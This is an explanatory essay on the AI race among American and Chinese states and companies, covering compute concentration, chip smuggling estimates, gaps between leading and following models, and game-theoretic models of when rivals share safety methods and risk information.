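# The AI race among a few states and companies, and what it does to joint research and the sharing of risk information

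## What is the AI race, and what could the racers share?

The "AI race" is the competition among a few states and companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence and gain the wealth and power they expect from it. It centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models learn from vast amounts of text, images and other data, and can write, translate, program or work on scientific problems without a separate design for each task. As of December 2026, the leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. China's best-known developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Nvidia designs most of the chips this work depends on, and Huawei is its main Chinese challenger. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings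 by the independent research group Epoch AI.

The rivals face some of the same dangers. A criminal can use an American or a Chinese model to look for flaws in a hospital's software, and the people best placed to notice this ability work for competing companies. They decide whether to tell anyone, and whom, partly based on what they think a rival would do with the information.

### How a frontier model is made

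The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are developed. Developers first collect, clean and sort data, much of it from the internet. Then, in pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it when its output is wrong. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, connect it to filters, search tools and a chat window, and release it. After release, they keep improving it with what they learn from users.

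The largest share of the money goes to compute, the computing capacity of the chips used to train and run models. Analysts often measure it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. By Epoch AI's reading of its accounts, Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. An estimate based on press reports puts Anthropic's 2025 compute bill, including the cost of serving customers, at roughly $6.8 billion out of $9.7 billion in expenses.

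Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods that partly overlap with 2024, so their researchers had money for far fewer failed experiments.

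Researchers tend to move to where they can run such experiments. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, yet the United States attracts the most talented. Leading companies also have an advantage in data, even though much of it is on the open internet. Sorting it takes a great deal of labour, a company with many users learns from their feedback, and a company with a strong model and spare chips can generate more data of its own.

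Competing in the AI race requires a lot of capital. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute before its stock market listing.

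Followers can spend less because they can read the leaders' publications, hear rumours, or learn that something is possible. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu examined the accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai for signs that followers were catching up cheaply, and found the evidence inconclusive. Still, a laboratory that has paid for many failed experiments has an obvious reason to keep its successful ones secret.

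### Three rivalries

The American and Chinese governments are competing for military strength, economic power and influence over the world's technology. In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The Biden administration responded in October 2022 with broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Export controls are government rules on which goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign countries or persons. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

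Companies compete for customers, chips, staff and investors, and their closest competitor is often nearby. A developer that holds back a model for more tests may lose business to one that does not. Companies in the same country also want different things from their government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided.

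The scale of private investment gives the companies some independence from their states. According to Segal, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The leading laboratories also understand their models better than regulators do, so an American official who wanted to warn Beijing about a dangerous capability might first have to learn of it from a company. Segal writes that the Communist Party is more clearly in command in China, although the interests of companies and the state do not always align there either.

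Other governments are trying to avoid depending on the leaders. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain a strong position in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, data centres or talent. Segal doubts that this will be enough if models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy and capital, and thinks the leaders could become impossible to catch if AI speeds up AI research. Large companies could also cut a weaker state off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. These countries need to know about the risks of models they did not build, but most have little to offer in exchange for that information.

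### What could be shared

People discussing sharing often use "cooperation" for anything from a joint statement to a shared laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view or pursue agreed goals separately, and collaborate when they do the work together. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is an example of coordination, because ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions for AI while each government remained free to act on the statement alone.

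**Joint research** has a well-known precedent in Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which let signals skip layers so that engineers can train much deeper networks than before. Microsoft gained access to Chinese talent, and AI researchers everywhere gained a better method. China's technology industry also gained, which was a drawback for anyone who wanted to preserve an American lead. For example, the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

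Sharing safety work can also help a rival build more capable AI, an effect called capability spillover. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models less harmful, but it also makes them better products.

**Shared evaluation** is narrower. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name. Ten institutes and government offices form the International Network, which was founded in 2024 and renamed in December 2025. The American and British institutes have carried out evaluations together, and such joint work lets two governments pool scarce experts and check each other's methods.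 The developer has to grant model access, which exposes a valuable secret to more people. Model access means the terms on which an outsider may study a model, from sending it queries to inspecting its weights. The governments also take a risk, because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon draws on knowledge about such weapons that a partner might not otherwise have.

**Risk information** is knowledge about dangerous capabilities, failures, attacks or incidents that would help others protect themselves. A case from late 2026 shows how selectively it is shared. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter stayed secret for months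 and that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied with the request.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Everyone else learned of it on December 2, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which the companies confirmed the findings but withheld their methods.

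The US government gained time to prepare, and Britain gained from its alliance. Countries without such a tie learned in December that something was wrong, but not which algorithms were at fault. There is a good argument for withholding the details, since they would help thieves as well as defenders, and each additional recipient could leak them. The warning was of some use even without them. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive American networks which unapproved encryption methods to find and remove, and Anthropic and OpenAI both moved up the switch to safer standards in their own systems to the first half of 2027. The companies also gave up some freedom over research that they consider legitimate and useful to defenders.

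Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both sides stood to gain from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything else about the weapons. For AI, governments can agree on an incident channel, which they use to alert each other to serious AI incidents, as the United States and China did in 2026.

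### Why harm crosses borders

Developers sell access to their models over the internet, so a system from one country is soon used in many. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, now underlie applications in health care, finance and other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one of these models can spread to everything built on it. Replacing the model with a competitor's may not help, because separately developed models can have similar weaknesses.

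A closed model runs only through its developer's service or a licensed host, where staff can monitor its use and correct faults. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which greatly helps researchers and small firms. But the developer cannot recall the model, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and use it without anyone monitoring them.

Suppose a company in one country discovers that its newest model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. It adds a safeguard and tells no one. A year later a developer abroad, who has never thought to test for this, releases an open-weight model with the same ability, and someone in a third country downloads it. The third country suffers because the second developer didn't know about the danger, which the first company could have explained in a short message. The first company's own regulator may not have known either,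 because much of what developers learn about failures in training and internal tests stays inside the company.

International action has drawbacks. Negotiations are slow, common rules limit national sovereignty, and governments that all adopt one approach learn less about the alternatives. These objections apply more strongly to global rules than to sharing warnings about risks, which doesn't require common rules.

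### Is "race" the right word?

Many American politicians and executives describe AI development as a literal race. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as highly competent humans. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) documents. Such statements rest on the belief that the first country to reach AGI could gain a lasting advantage over all others.

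Critics reply that China is not in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, as Transformer notes in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Beijing also has not gathered the country's compute into one project. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as one between companies, most of them American.

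Critics also ask who benefits from calling AI development a race. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models before release, a campaign website financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such warnings as a political tool that limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

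The fact that lobbyists profit from a claim is weak evidence against it, and published plans are an imperfect guide to what a government intends. But the critics seem to me right on at least one point. The companies are plainly racing, but the public evidence that the two governments are racing towards AGI is thin for China and mixed for the United States. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were racing. "Rivalry" is a safer word for the relation between the two states.

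What the racers can share depends on what kind of race it is. If two governments are competing for a decisive prize, each has reason to see the other's gain as its own loss. They can then safely share only information that protects both without revealing much, as with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If the race is mainly commercial, the chief obstacles are trade secrets and fear of losing customers, which a government can address at home, for instance by requiring companies to report incidents.

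The two readings can also both be right, because talk of a race may start one. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the rhetoric and the competition as separate sources of risk. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

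## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. If only a few firms can build a dangerous system, a few people could agree on how to handle it, but if other developers can match that system within a year, many more people need to know what it can do.

### Who owns the chips

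Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or roughly five million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

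Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so the researchers worked out ownership mostly from company accounts. They used revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had delivered. They then converted each type into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second with an H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s.

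The hardest part was finding out who had bought Nvidia's chips. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of each customer's share and checked them against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Meta spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia just as it was putting more money into AI, so the researchers raised the share to about 13%. They assigned Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's to China. They then ran the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers and took the median.

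The unit is crude because peak speed leaves out memory and the rate at which chips exchange data, both of which matter when a model is serving users. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of findings updated in November 2026, includes an index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute counted in the usual way grew 2.6-fold. The rated speed of Huawei's chips may also overstate their performance in practice.

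China's 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two kinds of evidence. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or that middlemen diverted, and the authorities have presumably caught only part of the trade. This export evidence gives a median of about 530,000. Journalists have also counted sellers in China and asked how much they sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. Both calculations use some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

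A later industry estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts might be very roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range, although some of those chips may have arrived in 2026.

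The general picture stays the same when Epoch AI's estimates are added. The median brings China's share of the world's compute to between 8% and 9%, and the top of the range brings it to about 13%.

### Where the chips stand

Companies in the AI supply chain may operate outside their home countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) split the chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries' firms are active in each one and where the work takes place. Swiss companies are active in nine elements, but Switzerland hosts work on only one. Vietnamese companies are active in one, while Vietnam hosts work on four, including chip assembly and testing.

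Researchers have tried to measure where AI compute is located by counting data centres, but this works poorly for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such data and warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Customs records are another source. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, where workers join the processor to its memory, so trade data can show where the chips went next. Epoch AI used such records to estimate shares of computing power since 2022, at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

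Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between China's 5% share by ownership and its 10% share by location. Customs officers can record a server that no American company admits to having sold there. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two estimates also cover different periods, since the ownership estimate stops at the end of 2025.

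Other arrangements also make the two measures differ. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China, which American rules generally allowed as of early 2026. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American company, the chips count as American by ownership and Malaysian by location, and the model counts as Chinese.

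Claims about the size of the American lead should therefore state which measure they use. Dividing 71% by 5% gives about fourteen to one, but this compares only five American companies with all of China. Comparing shares by location gives seven to one, the figure Dan Wang also uses in *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency. Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Hosting a data centre and hosting a company's headquarters also give a government different kinds of power. It can inspect the data centre and put pressure on the company, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection by itself amounts to control.

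### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10% to 15%. These estimates are more tentative than those for ownership because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier research and other uses.

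Much of the remaining compute runs more ordinary services. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Meta needs many chips to choose which posts and ads people see. Smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for biology or robotics also use some of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so they barely appear in the ownership figures. They sometimes rent from competitors. Google supplies Anthropic with chips while selling rival models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Companies that compete for the same customers can evidently make very large deals with each other when both sides gain.

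The leading laboratories hold a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up that difference in growth. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. They could not keep growing that much faster than the total for long after that, because chip production would limit their growth.

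### One manufacturer in Taiwan

The rivals all depend on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not make them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. An AI chip needs advanced logic circuits, fast memory and packaging that joins them, and a shortage of any one delays the finished product. Demand for all three is putting growing strain on the supply chain, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

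Huawei is the main exception, though still a small one. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, but China more. Epoch AI used tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace how a chip shortage would spread through the two economies, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. Chip production in Taiwan is the most concentrated part of the field, and neither of the two leading countries can quickly replace it.

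### Who releases the models

Frontier AI development looks less concentrated when measured by the number of models. The *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. Researchers judge a model notable if it advances the state of the art, attracts many citations or comes into wide use. A cheap model can qualify alongside one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so we can infer little about the two countries' resources from these counts.

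Companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models in 2025. A university laboratory can still find a flaw in a model or invent a better method, but it can rarely afford to build a frontier system to test the method on. Academics who want to study the newest models need a company's permission or an open-weight substitute.

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in the database that Poleg charts by country in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The figures are less certain for recent models because, since early 2025, leading developers have disclosed little about how they trained their closed models.

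### How far behind are the followers?

By March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*. The scores come from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The leading models scored around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), or about 56%. These votes reflect the kind of questions people ask on a public website, so models with similar scores can still differ greatly in other abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

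Later estimates measure the gap as the time since the leaders were as good as the followers are now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Being open-weight and being Chinese should therefore be treated as separate possible disadvantages.

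In October, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Wang estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones overall. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and cites export controls, China's still-maturing chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation.

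These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A developer can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks without making it as useful for long or unusual tasks, so a three-month gap in scores may mean a larger gap in practice. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI used to find weaknesses in cryptography. The true gap between what the leaders have and what anyone can download is probably longer than the benchmarks suggest, though none of the estimates reaches a year.

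### Many chips, short leads

The United States has at least seven times as much compute as China, but its lead in models is short, partly because training a good model takes far less compute than running it for hundreds of millions of people. Followers may also need fewer experiments because they can copy some of the leaders' work. A follower with a tenth of the resources may be able to build a model that is nearly as good, but not to run as many copies of it.

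Parrack thinks the extra copies matter most. On this view, America's advantage in compute matters much more than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of AI research, more chips will mean more researchers and more experiments at once, as well as more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. The supply of new chips supports this argument. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's chips. All the compute in Chinese hands at the end of 2025 came to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including the median estimate of smuggled chips.

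But a country's chips do not belong to a single project. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. At the end of 2025, a Chinese project with every chip in the country would have had about as much compute as OpenAI alone. In practice, Chinese companies also compete with each other, and pooling all their chips would leave them none to run their products. Still, the comparison shows that much of the American advantage comes from adding together the compute of competing companies.

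The kind of concentration that matters depends on the danger. A country that wants the greatest economic or military power from AI needs many chips, which few countries can get, while a criminal needs only one sufficiently good model and enough compute to run it. If Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity holds, a company that discovers a new hacking ability in its closed model has about half a year before someone can download a model with the same ability. Perhaps three to five companies could discover such a danger first, which should make it easier to agree on who gives the warning. Those who need the warning include every developer a few months behind, many of them in China.

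## Why would competitors in a race hold back from sharing?

A company that warns rivals behind it about a danger may also help them catch up, because the warning can reveal what its own AI can do. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when this is a good reason to keep quiet. Their models greatly simplify companies and states, but they show which assumptions lead to secrecy and which to cooperation.

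### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish their AI.

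Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes that outcome. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since a company may simply expect the winner to take all its customers.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it just manages this, its payoff is almost *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower's payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

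*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, before the follower has a reason to lower its own safety and overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

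With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but it would gain nothing, because staying behind is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the leader shares some of its work, its lead might shrink to 0.3. If it then kept its safety at 0.8, the follower could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it gets by staying behind. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6, which doubles the chance of disaster to 40%. Even the follower is worse off, because staying behind is now worth only 0.3.

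The leader can keep its safety level at 0.8 if sharing also reduces enmity to 0.375, since 0.3/0.375 = 0.8. Enmity has to fall by the same proportion as the lead, in this case by a quarter. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects, but they do not model how much these steps would shrink the lead. A leader can share without any loss of safety if its lead stays at least as large as enmity. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the lead falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the leader can still take every precaution.

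### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team's choice of safety level also depends on what it knows about its own and other teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The highest capability a team can have is μ. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does, so the race is safer. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2 and enmity set to 1.

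| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take large risks if they are weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even two very strong teams will cut corners on safety if their capabilities are close. A team that knows no one's capability, not even its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut would only add risk.

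Making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams, and with μ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The chance falls to 50% when teams know no team's capability, including their own.

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the danger because they make it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win.

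These results concern knowledge of a rival's strength. A safety method is different because it changes how much capability a team gives up to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues do not model this, but their reasoning extends to it. In their model, a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Suppose a new method lets both teams give up only three quarters of a unit instead. The leader's safety can then rise to Δ/(0.75*e*), so a lead (Δ) of 0.3 with an enmity (*e*) of 0.5 again allows a safety level of 0.8. A shared method can therefore make up for some loss of lead.

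The extension alone does not give the leader a reason to share, because the leader would be even safer if it kept the method to itself. But the extension assumes that the leader always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the follower might win, or might cause a disaster without winning, the leader has good reason to want the follower to use the method too.

A company that warns that its model can now break into a certain kind of network also reveals its progress to rivals. They learn much less from a description of how criminals evade a filter and how to fix the filter.

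### When the leader may lose

Luck plays a part in research, so the strongest team does not always finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the earlier model to allow for this. Two states each have a performance level *k*, which is capability minus safety, and state 1 wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

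where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is decisiveness, or how much a small advantage counts. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, and 73% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its lead divided by enmity, as before.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn that they are close. In one of the article's numerical examples, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. A government that believes exaggerated claims about imminent breakthroughs may treat a race as more decisive than it is and take unnecessary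 risks.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 illustrates the danger of openness. It publicly demonstrated Soviet progress and led the United States, which was close behind, to speed up its own satellite programme. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and there may well be counterexamples.

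The same article includes a version in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where companies that trail the leader also release models, and it strengthens the case for sharing safety methods with them.

Sharing safety methods can still backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that repeatedly choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Suppose neither would use a weapon that had a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If a shared safety method cuts this to 15%, both may decide to use it, and the risk rises from zero to at least 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. A larger improvement would be welcome, and so would a small one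 if the states were going to use the weapon anyway. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the danger.

They also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A follower with little chance of winning tends to give up, but one that is hostile and fairly capable may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. If that follower catches up, it can compete just as well with a safer version of the technology. Helping a follower may therefore reduce the danger in some races and increase it in others. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology.

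### When rivals can react

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time to anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

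A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing leads to disaster. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria.

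In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it alone. If a firm with a small lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Appeals to the firm's own interest will therefore not make it slow down unless it expects its rival to respond.

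Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its newest model until release, it can race until then and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms may keep to the safe pace only if the delay before a rival can detect racing is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten that delay.

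This is nearly the opposite of the finding that public knowledge is dangerous, because the two models treat timing differently. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so information can only help it decide how much risk to take. In the second model, a firm can punish a rival for racing if it finds out. Developers now release models every few months and revise their plans in between, so the second model seems to me closer to the present situation. The first may fit better if a single breakthrough decides the race.

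Rivalry is one of several reasons developers might go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also considers their impatience and the danger they impose on others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the role of rivalry. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices. Participants' taste for risk alone could not explain those choices. The experiment is better evidence of how people react to competition than of what a board or a government would do.

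### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

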